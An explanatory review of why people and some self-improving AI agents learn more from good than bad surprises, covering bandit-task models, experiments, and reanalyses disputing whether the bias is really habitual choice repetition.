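# Unequal learning from wins and losses in people and in self-improving AI agents

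## How learning from good and bad surprises is modelled

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A learner acts, gets an outcome, and becomes more or less likely to act that way again. The term covers both a branch of computer science and the models that psychologists fit to the choices of people and animals. In the simplest of these models, good and bad surprises of the same size change the learner's estimates by the same amount. People often seem to learn more from the good ones. Some software agents that adapt to verdicts on their own work have the same imbalance because a designer put it there. The question is whether a learner that responds more to wins than to losses comes to overrate what it picks, and whether it then keeps picking it for that reason.

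### The bandit task and the basic rule

Most of the evidence comes from the bandit task, named after the slot machine, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options that pay with unknown probabilities. *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017) describes a version given to 85 volunteers. On each trial, a person saw two abstract symbols, pressed a key to choose one, and either won €0.50 or did not. Each symbol paid with a fixed probability of 25% or 75%, and each pair came up 24 times. In some pairs both symbols had the same probability, so the payoffs could not justify a lasting preference for either one.

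The usual model of such choices has a learning part and a choosing part. For the learning part, the learner keeps a number Q for each option, its estimate of what that option pays. When it chooses an option and sees the outcome R, it works out the prediction error, which is the outcome received minus the outcome expected:

δ = R − Q

It then moves the estimate by a fraction of that error:

new Q = Q + α × δ

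This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which dates from 1972, and the fraction α is the learning rate. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Woo, Balaji and Soltani, 2025) counts a win as 1 and a miss as 0, and starts every estimate at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, a first win raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, and a miss on the next try lowers it to 0.48. Over many trials, the estimate fluctuates around the option's true win rate, and the fluctuations are smaller when α is smaller. The estimate for an option the learner didn't choose stays the same, because the learner didn't see whether it would have won.

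The choosing part is normally the softmax rule. For two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

where β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow the estimates. At β = 0 the learner tosses a coin. At β = 5 it picks an option whose estimate is 0.1 higher about 62% of the time, and one whose estimate is 0.5 higher about 92% of the time. (Some papers divide by a temperature where others multiply by an inverse temperature, so a large value of "β" can mean either very random or very strict choice.) Only the difference between the two estimates enters the rule. A learner who overrates both options by the same amount therefore behaves exactly like an accurate one, and overrating matters only when it is uneven.

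### Two learning rates

To let good and bad surprises count differently, modellers split the learning rate in two:

new Q = Q + α+ × δ when δ is positive
new Q = Q + α− × δ when δ is negative

If the two rates are equal, the model is the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Lefebvre and colleagues call learning "optimistic" when α+ is larger and "pessimistic" when α− is larger. Optimistic learning is more commonly called positivity bias. Which rate applies depends on the sign of the surprise, not the sign of the outcome, so getting nothing is a good surprise for someone who expected to lose fifty cents.

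When experiments also show people what the rejected option would have paid, people learn more from bad news about that option than from good news. Researchers call the overall pattern confirmation bias, meaning that people learn more from any outcome that favours their choice. As Lefebvre and colleagues pointed out, an experiment that shows only the chosen option's outcome cannot distinguish confirmation bias from a general tendency to learn more from good news.

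### Where the estimate settles

Suppose a learner keeps choosing an option that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A win produces a prediction error of 1 − Q, which the learner multiplies by α+. A miss produces an error of −Q, which it multiplies by α−. The average change per trial is then

p × α+ × (1 − Q) − (1 − p) × α− × Q

The estimate drifts upward while this is positive and downward while it is negative, so it settles where the average change is zero. Solving for Q gives

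Q = pα+ / (pα+ + (1 − p)α−)

In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) take this method from a 2013 paper by Cazé and van der Meer and use it to derive a longer version that also covers the outcomes a learner sees for options it rejects. They call the point where the estimate settles a stochastic fixed point, because individual outcomes keep moving the estimate and only its average stays constant.

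For an option that pays half the time, with α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, the formula gives 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. At that value a win raises the estimate by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a miss lowers it by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the two cancel. With equal learning rates the formula gives 0.5, the true value. "Optimism" here means that the learner still expects three wins in four from an option that delivers two, however many trials there are and even though none of the information is false.

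The learning rates affect where the estimate settles only through their ratio. Rates of 0.03 and 0.01 also lead to 0.75, but more slowly and with less fluctuation. Expressed as odds, the settled estimate is the true odds of winning multiplied by α+/α−. With a ratio of three, even odds become three to one. An option that pays a quarter of the time ends up with an estimate of 0.5, and one that pays three quarters of the time with 0.9. Simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues agree with this formula. For an option that paid 65% of the time, the unbiased learner's estimate settled near 0.65 and the biased learner's close to 0.8. The formula gives 0.81 for the moderate bias they tried, with rates of 0.35 and 0.15.

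A better option still ends up with a higher inflated estimate than a worse one, provided the learner has tried both often enough. The gap between the estimates can widen or shrink, which is why the bias can either raise or lower earnings. A learner that has tried only one option can rank the two wrongly. Suppose option A gives a reward 40% of the time and option B 60%, and the learner has spent its first trials on A, so B still has its starting estimate of 0.5. With equal learning rates, A's estimate falls to about 0.4, and at β = 5 the learner now chooses A only 38% of the time. With rates of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, A's estimate settles at about 0.67, and the learner chooses A about 70% of the time. It will still try B now and then, and those trials will lift B's estimate towards 0.82 and eventually correct the error. But the bias makes the error last longer, especially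 when the learner's choices follow its estimates strictly. According to *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, people with this bias are too confident that they chose correctly, and therefore too confident about the reward.

### Unequal learning as equal learning plus a bonus

There is another way to write the two-rate rule, and it explains a difficulty that runs through the whole subject. Any two numbers are their average plus and minus half their difference. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* uses this form for its learning rates, with γ + φ after positive errors and γ − φ after negative ones. Write m for the average rate, (α+ + α−)/2, and d for half the difference, (α+ − α−)/2. After a good surprise the update is mδ + dδ. After a bad one it is mδ − dδ, and since δ is then negative, −dδ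 is a positive number. Both cases therefore come to the same expression:

change in Q = m × δ + d × |δ|

The first term is ordinary learning with a single rate. When α+ exceeds α−, the second term is never negative, so it acts as a bonus for the option just chosen, whether the learner won or lost.

With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, m is 0.2 and d is 0.1. Starting from an estimate of 0.5, a win raises the estimate by 0.15, of which 0.10 is the equal part and 0.05 is the bonus. A miss lowers it by 0.05, because the equal part subtracts 0.10 and the bonus adds back 0.05. The long-run estimate is 0.75 because, at that level, the equal part's average pull back towards 0.5 exactly offsets the average bonus.

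Under the softmax rule, the bonus makes the learner more likely to repeat its last choice. For example, two options both have a value of 0.5 before the learner tries one of them, and β is 5. An equal learner with a rate of 0.2 chooses the same option again with probability 62% after a win and 38% after a miss, so it repeats its choice half the time if wins and misses are equally common. The unequal learner chooses it again with probability 68% after a win and 44% after a miss, an average of 56%. The gap between wins and misses is nearly the same for both learners, but the unequal learner is more likely to repeat its choice after either outcome.

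When the learner also sees the rejected option's outcome and has a confirmation bias, the rejected option gets a similar penalty, equal to d times the absolute size of its own prediction error. The bias then raises the chosen option's value and lowers the rejected option's, which strengthens the push towards repeating the choice. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) lists this repetition of earlier choices despite contradictory evidence among the prominent effects of confirmatory learning rates, and calls it choice hysteresis.

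### Repetition that has nothing to do with outcomes

A learner may also tend to repeat past choices regardless of their outcomes, which is called perseveration. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, suggest that this tendency can come from habit, and that the opposite tendency, to switch choices, can come from a taste for novelty.

The standard way to model it is a choice trace: a second number, C, for each option, which records how often and how recently the learner chose it. After each choice,

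C of the chosen option moves up to C + τ(1 − C)
C of the other option moves down to C + τ(0 − C)

Outcomes appear nowhere in these lines. The trace joins the estimates only at the moment of choice:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B) − φ(C_A − C_B)))

Here φ is the strength of the tendency, positive for repeating and negative for alternating. The rate τ sets how much earlier choices matter. At τ = 1 only the last choice has an effect, while at smaller values the effect builds up over a run of the same choice. For example, if τ is 0.3, φ is 1.5, both traces start at zero, and the learner values the two options equally, it chooses A again with probability 61% after choosing A once and 73% after choosing A three times in a row.

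The two mechanisms look much alike in a record of choices, although one changes what the learner believes about an option and the other changes only what it does. They can also be modelled in similar ways. *Three heads are better than two*, which compares people learning alone and in groups, uses a model that adds a fixed amount to the chosen option's estimate after every outcome and treats that amount as the choice trace. The bonus d × |δ| differs only in that it grows with the surprise.

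Positivity bias and perseveration can produce similar choices, so a model that includes only one can fit the effects of the other. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated learners with equal learning rates and a choice trace, then fitted a two-rate model without a trace to their choices. The fit returned a larger α+ than α−, even though the learners had no such bias. When they simulated a real positivity bias and fitted a model that had only a trace, the fit returned perseveration. The obvious remedy is a model with both parts, but how well that works on human data is still disputed.

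The size of the bonus could distinguish the two. The bonus depends on surprise, so it shrinks to zero for an option whose payoff the learner can predict, whereas a habit persists. Once the estimate has moved, the bonus also differs between wins and misses. With the rates used above and an estimate of 0.75, it is 0.075 after a miss and only 0.025 after a win. These are second-order effects in noisy choices, so they are hard to detect with 24 trials per pair of symbols.

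### An agent with a judge

In a bandit task, the learner can see directly whether the fifty cents arrived. Software agents built on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, often have no such clear outcome to learn from. A self-improving agent uses feedback to change its own later behaviour. It can change how likely it is to pick each method, store notes and skills for later use, or alter the parameters of the underlying model. When there is no automatic way to mark the work, the feedback often comes from a judge, a language model that evaluates the agent's output.

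The agent in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026) is close to a bandit learner. It chooses among eleven prompting strategies. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) explains that these are short instructions placed in front of a task, such as to work step by step or to cite evidence. Each strategy has a weight, which is the probability that the agent picks it. In every round the agent draws a strategy, and a language model answers the task twice, once with that strategy and once with a fixed rival, the step-by-step instruction. The judge compares the two answers. If the drawn strategy wins, the agent raises that strategy's weight by 8%; if not, it lowers the weight by 4%. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. The language model itself does not change, and *Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu,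 2026) describes the agent as adapting "without parameter updates".

The two step sizes, 0.08 and 0.04, correspond to α+ and α−. The imbalance in this agent can therefore be read directly from the code, whereas in people researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Unlike the human model, the agent keeps no expectation of winning, so it has no prediction error, and a win changes the weight by the same percentage whether or not it was a surprise. The formula for the long-run estimate would therefore need changes before it could be applied to this agent.

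A judge can also introduce an error that the bandit task doesn't have, a false pass, in which it marks a failure as a success. The earlier example had a learner with a single learning rate and an option that succeeds half the time. If a judge supplies the outcomes and passes every success but also half of the failures, the learner sees wins 75% of the time and its estimate settles at 0.75. Learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 produced the same estimate from accurate outcomes, so someone has to check the verdicts against the work to tell which of the two happened.

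## Experiments on how people learn from wins and losses

In a laboratory task, the researcher sets the payoffs and the computer reports them accurately, so a failure can't be recorded as a success. Researchers still have to estimate the person's learning rates, α+ and α−. They choose trial values for the two rates and for β, run the model through the outcomes the person saw, and calculate the probability it assigns to each next choice the person made. A computer then searches for the values that make the whole series of choices most probable. A model with two learning rates can always fit at least as well as a model with one, so researchers compare them using a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is better when lower and adds a penalty for every extra parameter.

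### Learning about the chosen option

Lefebvre and colleagues used this method in two experiments with the symbol task described earlier. Each person saw four pairs of symbols 24 times each, for a total of 96 choices. In one pair both symbols paid 25% of the time, in another both paid 75% of the time, and in the remaining two one symbol paid 25% of the time and the other 75%. In the first experiment, 50 people did the task in a brain scanner and won either €0.50 or nothing on each trial. They believed they were playing for real money, but everyone received €80. In the second, 35 people did the task outside a scanner, won or lost €0.50 on each trial, and received their earnings plus a fixed sum.

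In the first experiment, the average fitted learning rates were 0.36 after good surprises and 0.22 after bad ones. In the second, where a miss cost money, they were 0.45 and 0.18. The bias was at least as large in the second experiment, so people in the first weren't learning less from misses merely because they cost nothing.

Adding the second learning rate improved the fit modestly. Based on the likelihoods that Lefebvre and colleagues report for the first experiment, the equal-rate model gave each actual choice a probability of about 63% on average and the two-rate model about 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

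Those averages combine two groups of people. By BIC, the two-rate model described 25 of the 50 people better, and the single-rate model described the other 25 better. The fitted rates after good and bad surprises were 0.27 and 0.04 in the first group, and 0.45 and 0.41 in the second. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they learned from good surprises, but the first group almost ignored bad ones. A learner with rates of exactly 0.27 and 0.04 would eventually expect a win 69% of the time from a symbol that pays 25% of the time. Lefebvre and colleagues advise caution about the absolute sizes of these rates, because the first group also followed its estimates more strictly when choosing. The second group could still have a small bias, since 96 choices per person may be too few for it to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for an extra parameter.

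Behaviour differed most clearly on the pair in which both symbols paid 25% of the time. Lefebvre and colleagues measured how often each person chose their more-chosen symbol. Someone tossing a coin would score about 58% over 24 trials, since one symbol usually comes out ahead by luck. People better described by the single-rate model scored 62%, and those better described by unequal rates scored 73%. In the second experiment, the figures were 62% and 74%. Where one symbol was better, the two groups in the first experiment chose it about equally often, on 74% and 78% of trials. So the people with unequal rates stuck with an arbitrary favourite but were not measurably worse at finding the better symbol when there was one. Their persistence is not independent evidence of unequal learning, because perseveration would also produce it.

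The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which rises with brain activity. When people saw an outcome, activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions that respond to reward, rose with the size of the prediction error. It rose more steeply in the group with unequal learning rates. Across all 50 people, the steepness correlated with the relative difference between the learning rates, at 0.43 in the striatum and 0.32 in the prefrontal region. When people were choosing, activity in the regions that tracked the value of the chosen option did not differ between the groups. The groups therefore differed in their response to outcomes, as expected if they learned differently. But the analysis fitted one slope to good and bad surprises together, so it did not show separately that the brain responds less to bad ones. Every win was also a good surprise, and Lefebvre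 and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell a response to money from a response to surprise.

### Learning about the rejected option

In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) showed some people the outcome of the option they had rejected, to distinguish confirmation bias from a general preference for good news. Twenty people saw only the outcome of their choice, and another twenty saw both outcomes. Each person made 192 choices over two sessions, winning or losing a point each time.

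For the people who saw both outcomes, the researchers fitted four learning rates: one for good and one for bad surprises about the chosen option, and the same two for the rejected option. People learned more from good surprises about the option they chose and more from bad surprises about the one they rejected. Palminteri and colleagues called this pattern a confirmation bias because a simple preference for good news would have made people learn more from good surprises about either option.

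A model with only two learning rates, one for outcomes that supported the choice and one for outcomes that went against it, fit the data better than the four-rate model. Its average BIC was 155, compared with 162 for the four-rate model (lower is better). A model with a tendency to repeat choices scored 165, and a model with a single learning rate scored 179. A model with one rate for all good surprises and one for all bad surprises scored 181, no better than the single-rate model. The later dispute over these fitted rates is partly about whether this comparison tested repetition fairly.

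Both experiments also included a pair of symbols whose payoffs reversed. For 12 trials one symbol won 83% of the time and the other 17%, and then the odds swapped for another 12 trials. Palminteri and colleagues split each group of twenty at the median by size of bias. The two halves did equally well with the pairs whose payoffs stayed the same. After the reversal, the more biased half chose the better symbol less often, whether or not they could see the rejected option's outcome. Across individuals, bias and correct choices after the reversal correlated at −0.66 in one experiment and −0.47 in the other.

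The two-rate rule explains why. Count a win as 1 and a miss as 0, and suppose the learner's estimate for the 83% symbol has settled before the reversal. With rates of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for misses, the estimate is about 0.94 and takes six consecutive misses to fall below one half, which is a long delay with only 12 trials left. A learner with a single rate of 0.2 starts from 0.83 and needs three. However, each correlation comes from only twenty people, and someone with a strong habit of repeating choices would also be slow to switch. The reversing pair made up a quarter of the trials, and Palminteri and colleagues note that people may not have realised that it required a different way of learning.

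### When the choice is someone else's

If the bias serves to confirm a choice, it should disappear when the learner did not make one. *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices* (Chambon, Théro and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments that mixed free choices with forced ones. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, gives the number of participants as about a hundred. On forced trials, the computer told participants which symbol to pick, but they still pressed the key and saw the outcome.

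People showed the usual confirmation bias on free trials but gave good and bad outcomes equal weight on forced trials. Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren’t Told What Choices to Make* adds that people also learned more slowly on forced trials, taking less from each outcome. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* likewise reports higher learning rates for free choices than for instructed ones.

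Chambon and colleagues also varied whether rewards were common or scarce, and whether people chose by pressing a key or by holding back from pressing. Neither changed the bias, according to the abstract quoted in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The key-press result suggests that the bias is tied to the decision rather than the movement. On the reward result, Stefano Palminteri told Scientific American that people could not adjust the bias to their surroundings and that it "seems to be hardwired."

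The forced trials are the best evidence in this group of experiments against a simple preference for good news, since the same person weighed the same kinds of outcomes differently in free and forced trials. They are weaker evidence against repetition as an explanation. If people tend to repeat the choices they made themselves but not the ones a computer made for them, fitting a model without a repetition term could make that tendency look like unequal learning on free trials only.

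A person's sense of having caused an outcome also matters when skill is involved. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had people hit cartoon moles on a touchscreen. The feedback depended on how close the hit was to the mole's centre in some stretches of trials and was random in others. The stretches averaged 28 trials, and people weren't told when they switched. After each hit, people saw the feedback and judged whether it reflected their skill or chance. The researchers analysed 51 of the 66 participants, excluding those who performed at chance or never varied their confidence ratings.

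People said "skill" significantly more often after a success than after a failure. Successes made up 56% of the feedback in the skill stretches and 50% in the random ones, so a success was only weak evidence of skill. In the model that Okamoto and colleagues fitted to these judgements, the pattern came partly from people overrating their own aim and partly from a stronger response to positive feedback in the skill condition. The fitted sensitivities are not the α+ and α− of a bandit task, because people here update a belief about the cause of the feedback rather than the value of a symbol. The experiment still suggests that people also learn less from failures because someone who blames a miss on luck has no reason to change anything.

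### How general the bias is

Studies of explicit beliefs had already found a similar pattern. When people estimate their risk of cancer or their salary after graduation, and then see the real statistics, they tend to revise their estimates more when the news is good. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a 2022 review by Palminteri and Maël Lebreton, argues that learning rates from reinforcement learning tasks generally show the same imbalance across different settings and species. Judging one's prospects and learning about a symbol therefore probably share a mechanism.

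Palminteri is also an author of the three studies above in which people chose between symbols, so results from other groups and other tasks are more valuable. Garrett and Daw used a task in which people decide which rewards are worth waiting for, and found that people raise their estimate of how rich an environment is more readily than they lower it. *Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained sequential foraging* reproduced the effect on behaviour in that task. People changed their standards more when they moved from a poor environment to a rich one than when they moved from a rich one to a poor one.

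Some of the fitted imbalances are extreme. In *Prediction-error-dependent processing of immediate and delayed positive feedback*, the median learning rate was 0.1 after positive feedback and practically zero after negative feedback, for both immediate and delayed feedback. *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* reports values of α− so small that the researchers also fitted a model with the rate fixed at zero. When they tested the method on simulated data, they could not recover the α− values used to generate the data. An estimate that close to zero is therefore only a rough sign that people changed little after a miss.

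People can also learn more about one item than the other from a single comparison. In *Asymmetric learning and adaptability to changes in relational structure during transitive inference*, people worked out a ranking from comparisons between pairs of items. A model that updated the winning and losing items at different rates predicted their answers better than one that updated both equally. Letting the rates reset after the ranking changed improved the predictions further. Winning here means ranking higher, not that the participant succeeded, so this imbalance is related to positivity bias but is not an example of it. The result shows that such an imbalance need not be a fixed trait of the learner.

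### Experiments that find no bias or the opposite one

Several experiments have found that people learn more from bad surprises than from good ones. In an often-cited data set of 16 people from Niv and colleagues, the learning rate was higher after bad surprises. Sugawara and Katahira found that this negative bias remained when the model also included a tendency to repeat choices.

*Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* (Rosenbaum, Grassie and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of task with 62 people aged 8 to 27. Participants chose between "point machines". Some trials paired a safe machine with a risky one of equal average value, for instance 40 points every time against an even chance of 0 or 80. An unequal learner values the safe machine correctly, because its payoff never varies, but misjudges the risky one. If α− is twice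 α+, the estimate for the 0-or-80 machine settles at about 27 points instead of 40. People chose the risky machine on 37% of these trials, and the fitted learning rates were on average higher for bad surprises than for good ones.

The researchers chose this design because neither a positive nor a negative bias earns more in it. In many earlier tasks a positive bias improves performance, so a high α+ could mean that people had adapted to the task. This explanation conflicts with Chambon and colleagues' finding that the bias stays the same when rewards become scarce, but it would help to explain why choices between a gamble and a sure payoff produce different results from choices between two uncertain symbols.

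People may avoid a gamble on the point machines because bad surprises lower their estimate of it, or because they don't value 80 points twice as much as 40. A model with one learning rate, in which each extra point is worth less than the last, fitted the choices about as well as the two-rate model. Rosenbaum and colleagues preferred the two-rate model because its simulated choices were slightly closer to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.89 for the other model.

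The negative bias grew from age 8 to about 17 and then shrank, mainly because α− was higher in adolescents than in children or adults. The task also included forced trials. Learning was more positively biased on free trials than on forced ones, in line with Chambon and colleagues, but the median bias was negative on both. Having a choice seems to have weakened the negative bias without reversing it. This comparison was exploratory, since a model with separate learning rates for free and forced trials fitted worse than one without them.

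Results for older adults are also inconsistent. *Neural correlates of reduced sensitivity to information about uncertainty during valuation* reports that both older and younger adults revised their valuations more after negative information, with no significant difference between the age groups. It also cites some earlier studies in which the imbalance is smaller in older people and others in which older people learn more from losses than younger people do.

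The choice of task doesn't explain every conflict. Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, gave 28 people pairs of symbols much like Lefebvre and colleagues', including pairs in which both symbols had a 25% chance of winning and pairs in which both had a 75% chance. When the researchers assumed that people began by expecting an even chance of winning, the two learning rates did not differ significantly. When they estimated each person's starting expectation from the data, α− was higher than α+. A second experiment, in which 30 people faced payoffs that drifted over time, also showed a negative bias once the model included starting expectations.

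The starting expectation determines how large the early surprises are. Ni and colleagues estimated that people began the winning task expecting only about 0.17. A first win is then a surprise of 0.83, but in a model that starts at 0.5, it is a surprise of only 0.5. The model can fit the large change in behaviour only by raising α+. Lefebvre and colleagues' estimates depend on the same kind of assumption about where learning begins, which could account for part of the positive bias they found.

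A similar change in assumptions removed the bias in *Learning From Success or Failure?*, which had more than four times as many participants as Lefebvre and colleagues' first experiment. The 225 participants showed a clear positivity bias when the model kept each learning rate constant throughout the task. When the model let the rates change over time, the average rates no longer differed.

### Expectations that sustain themselves

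In bandit tasks, researchers have to infer people's expectations from their choices. Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked people about their expectations directly in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*. Their 111 participants felt heat on the forearm, watched videos of other people in pain, or mentally rotated objects. Before each trial, they saw ten dots that supposedly showed how earlier participants had rated the same experience. A computer had actually generated the dots at random, with a high or low average unrelated to what came next. Participants rated how much pain or effort they expected, went through the trial, and then rated how much there had been.

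High dots raised both people's expectations and their later ratings in all three tasks. This influence faded a little over three days and up to 72 trials but remained substantial. If people simply learned from experience, it should have disappeared.

The researchers explain this by two effects. First, expectations change how intense the heat feels. In the fitted model, the expectation made up 16% to 22% of the reported intensity and the stimulus made up the rest. Second, people learn from this altered experience, and they learn more from prediction errors that agree with the dots. They revised their expectation more when the heat felt worse than expected after high dots, or milder than expected after low dots.

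Suppose the true intensity is 40 or 60 with equal chance whatever the dots show, and people learn at a rate of 0.3 from errors that agree with the dots and 0.1 from errors that don't. By the reasoning used earlier for an unequal learner, the expectation settles at 55 after high dots and 45 after low ones, although the true average is 50 in both cases. If expectations make up a fifth of the experience, the reported intensities then average 51 and 49. With a single learning rate, both expectations would still return to 50, but more slowly because expectations affect the experience.

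This is confirmation bias in a wider sense than Palminteri and colleagues', since people made no choices and the errors confirmed a hint from strangers. People learned more from bad news after high dots, so the bias is not a preference for good news. The result also doesn't depend wholly on a fitted learning model, because Yazdanpanah and colleagues found the same imbalance when they calculated learning rates directly, as the change in a person's stated expectation divided by the difference between the rating and the earlier expectation. The bias was only loosely a personal trait. People who had more of it in the pain task tended to have more of it in the effort task, with a correlation of 0.28, but their bias when feeling pain did not correlate reliably with their bias when watching it.

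Doubt about whether feedback is true may also bias learning. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) ran bandit tasks with groups of 104 and 204 people who never saw the true outcomes. In the larger study, three computerised sources reported whether the person had won. Their reports were true 100%, 75% and 50% of the time, so the third source's reports gave no information about the outcome. People knew these rates, and their bonus depended on the true outcomes.

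Participants learned most from the truthful source, as they should have, but in one of the two experiments they also learned from the worthless one. In both experiments, the advantage of positive reports over negative ones was a larger share of what people learned from a source when that source was unreliable. For example, if positive and negative reports have effects of 1.0 and 0.8 from a trusted source, and 0.3 and 0.1 from a doubtful one, the gap is 0.2 in both cases, but it is a much larger share of what the person learned from the doubtful source. Vidal-Perez and colleagues had predicted this larger share, reasoning that doubt lets people accept good news as true and dismiss bad news as a lie.

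*Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* proposes that interpreting ambiguous outcomes according to existing beliefs can improve learning, much as a statistician fills in missing data using the data available.

### From choices to a learning rule

Bandit experiments record which options people choose after each outcome. They can show that people keep choosing a favourite among equally good options, are slow to leave it after the payoffs reverse, and respond differently to the same outcome when a computer made the choice. Researchers use learning rates fitted to these choices to summarise behaviour, predict new choices and compare people. The fitted rates don't show that the brain keeps a running estimate of each option's value and multiplies good and bad surprises by different numbers.

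Researchers usually check their method by simulating learners with known learning rates and fitting the model to the simulated choices. When Palminteri and colleagues did this, the recovered values correlated with the true ones at between 0.70 and 0.89. This test shows that the fit finds the right rates if people learn by the two-rate rule, but it can't show whether they do, because the simulated learners are built to follow that rule.

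Model comparison has a similar limit, because it can only rank the models included. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* proposes a model outside the usual set, which explains learning from rewards as a combination of short-term memory for recent outcomes and habits that build up slowly. Across six data sets from a task with two possible errors for each picture, people tended to avoid the error they had made more often, so they clearly used negative feedback. They avoided it less well when they had more pictures to keep in mind, as expected if they relied largely on memory to avoid it. If such a learner remembers recent misses but forms habits from its choices, fitting the two-rate model to its behavior may still give a low α−, even though no part of the learner scales a prediction error by its sign.

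## Reanalyses that ask whether people learn unequally or just repeat themselves

In the earlier example of two equally valued options, an equal learner repeated its choice 62% of the time after a win and 38% after a miss. A mild habit, with τ = 0.25 and φ = 1 in the choice trace, raises these figures to 68% and 44%, exactly the same as for the learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and no habit. A two-rate model without a trace would therefore wrongly indicate a positivity bias in the habitual learner.

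Over longer runs of choices, a model that combines two learning rates with a choice trace should distinguish the two learners. Researchers dispute whether it does so with the few hundred choices a typical participant makes.

### Adding a gradual habit

Palminteri and colleagues included a repetition model in their 2017 comparison, and it scored worse than their model of confirmation bias. Sugawara and Katahira objected that this model set τ to 1, so that only the last choice from the same pair counted. If a habit builds up over several choices, the model captures only part of it, and unequal learning rates can account for the rest.

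Sugawara and Katahira refitted the data from the 20 people who had seen only the outcomes of their own choices. Without a repetition term, α+ was higher than α− (p = 0.03, meaning a difference this large would appear about 3% of the time if there were no real one). The p-value rose to 0.19 with a term for only the last choice and to 0.88 with a gradual trace of past choices, which also left the estimated bias close to zero. The 20 people who saw both outcomes still had a confirmation bias overall (p = 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant for the chosen or rejected option separately. In both groups, the best-scoring model had equal learning rates and a gradual trace.

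With only 20 people, a moderate bias could easily go undetected, so Sugawara and Katahira ran both versions of the task online with 143 people. When people saw only the chosen option's outcome, the bias was strong in the model with no choice trace, weaker with a last-choice term (p = 0.03) and undetectable with a gradual trace (p = 0.59). When they saw both outcomes, it was again undetectable with the gradual trace (p = 0.36). Palminteri's participants took as long as they liked to respond, but the online participants had 1.5 seconds, which may have made them rely more on habit.

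The trace left the negative bias in the data from Niv and colleagues about the same size. The estimated habit there was almost zero.

Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, which reanalysed 126,192 trials from 363 people in nine experiments, including the online one. Adding a gradual trace of past choices to the model significantly reduced the estimated bias, but the bias remained significant in most of the experiments and in a meta-analysis of all nine. Both sides were now using the same kind of model, and both assumed it would show no bias in someone who only repeated past choices out of habit.

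### Simulating people who only repeat themselves

Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested that assumption on data from the same four papers, which they count as ten experiments. Their method has five steps:

1. Fit each participant's choices with a model that has one learning rate and a choice trace. This describes the person as an equal learner with a habit.
2. Use the fitted values to simulate that person doing the same experiment 1,001 times.
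3. Fit the combined model to each simulated data set and record α+ − α−. The true difference is zero, so a consistent positive result is a false bias.
4. Pool the false biases from all participants. For an experiment with 20 people, draw 20 of these values at random and average them, then repeat this 10,000 times. The averages show what a group of 20 equal learners with similar habits could produce.
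5. Fit the combined model to the real choices and count how many of the 10,000 averages are at least as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% are, equal learning plus habit is an unlikely explanation.

When Vidal-Perez and colleagues used the original studies' fitting method, the third step produced a significant false bias in nine of the ten experiments. The fitted φ was also too low, because the fit attributed part of the habit to unequal learning. Simulated learners with a real confirmation bias and no habit did not falsely appear to have a habit. Sugawara and Katahira had found that the combined model recovered the truth, but they had tried it on one task with a few chosen parameter values. The new simulations covered all ten experiments and used values fitted to the real participants.

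### Why the combined model goes wrong

Part of the problem comes from priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the data about which parameter values are plausible. The original studies gave φ a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which pulls the estimated habit towards zero. In Palminteri's experiment with both outcomes shown, the equal-rate model fitted without priors gave an average φ of 2.43, which is very unlikely under this prior. If the prior keeps the estimated habit too weak to explain how often people repeat themselves, raising α+ above α− can make up the difference.

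Vidal-Perez and colleagues measured the size of these errors by simulating learners with both a habit and unequal rates. With priors, the recovered φ was on average 0.29 too low, and the recovered bias was 0.031 too high. Without priors, φ was only 0.13 too low, and the bias was 0.013 too low. However, even without priors, the fit gave learners who had a habit but no bias a small false bias on average.

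The remaining error comes from having too few trials. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated the Palminteri task at lengths from 96 to 9,600 trials. When they fitted the data without priors, they found a significant false bias until the data set reached about 7,000 trials, or 73 sessions of the original length. With priors, it took about 100,000 trials. The real experiments had between 96 and 720 trials per person. In short experiments the fit underestimates both learning rates, but the underestimate of α− is larger and persists over more trials, which looks like a positivity bias.

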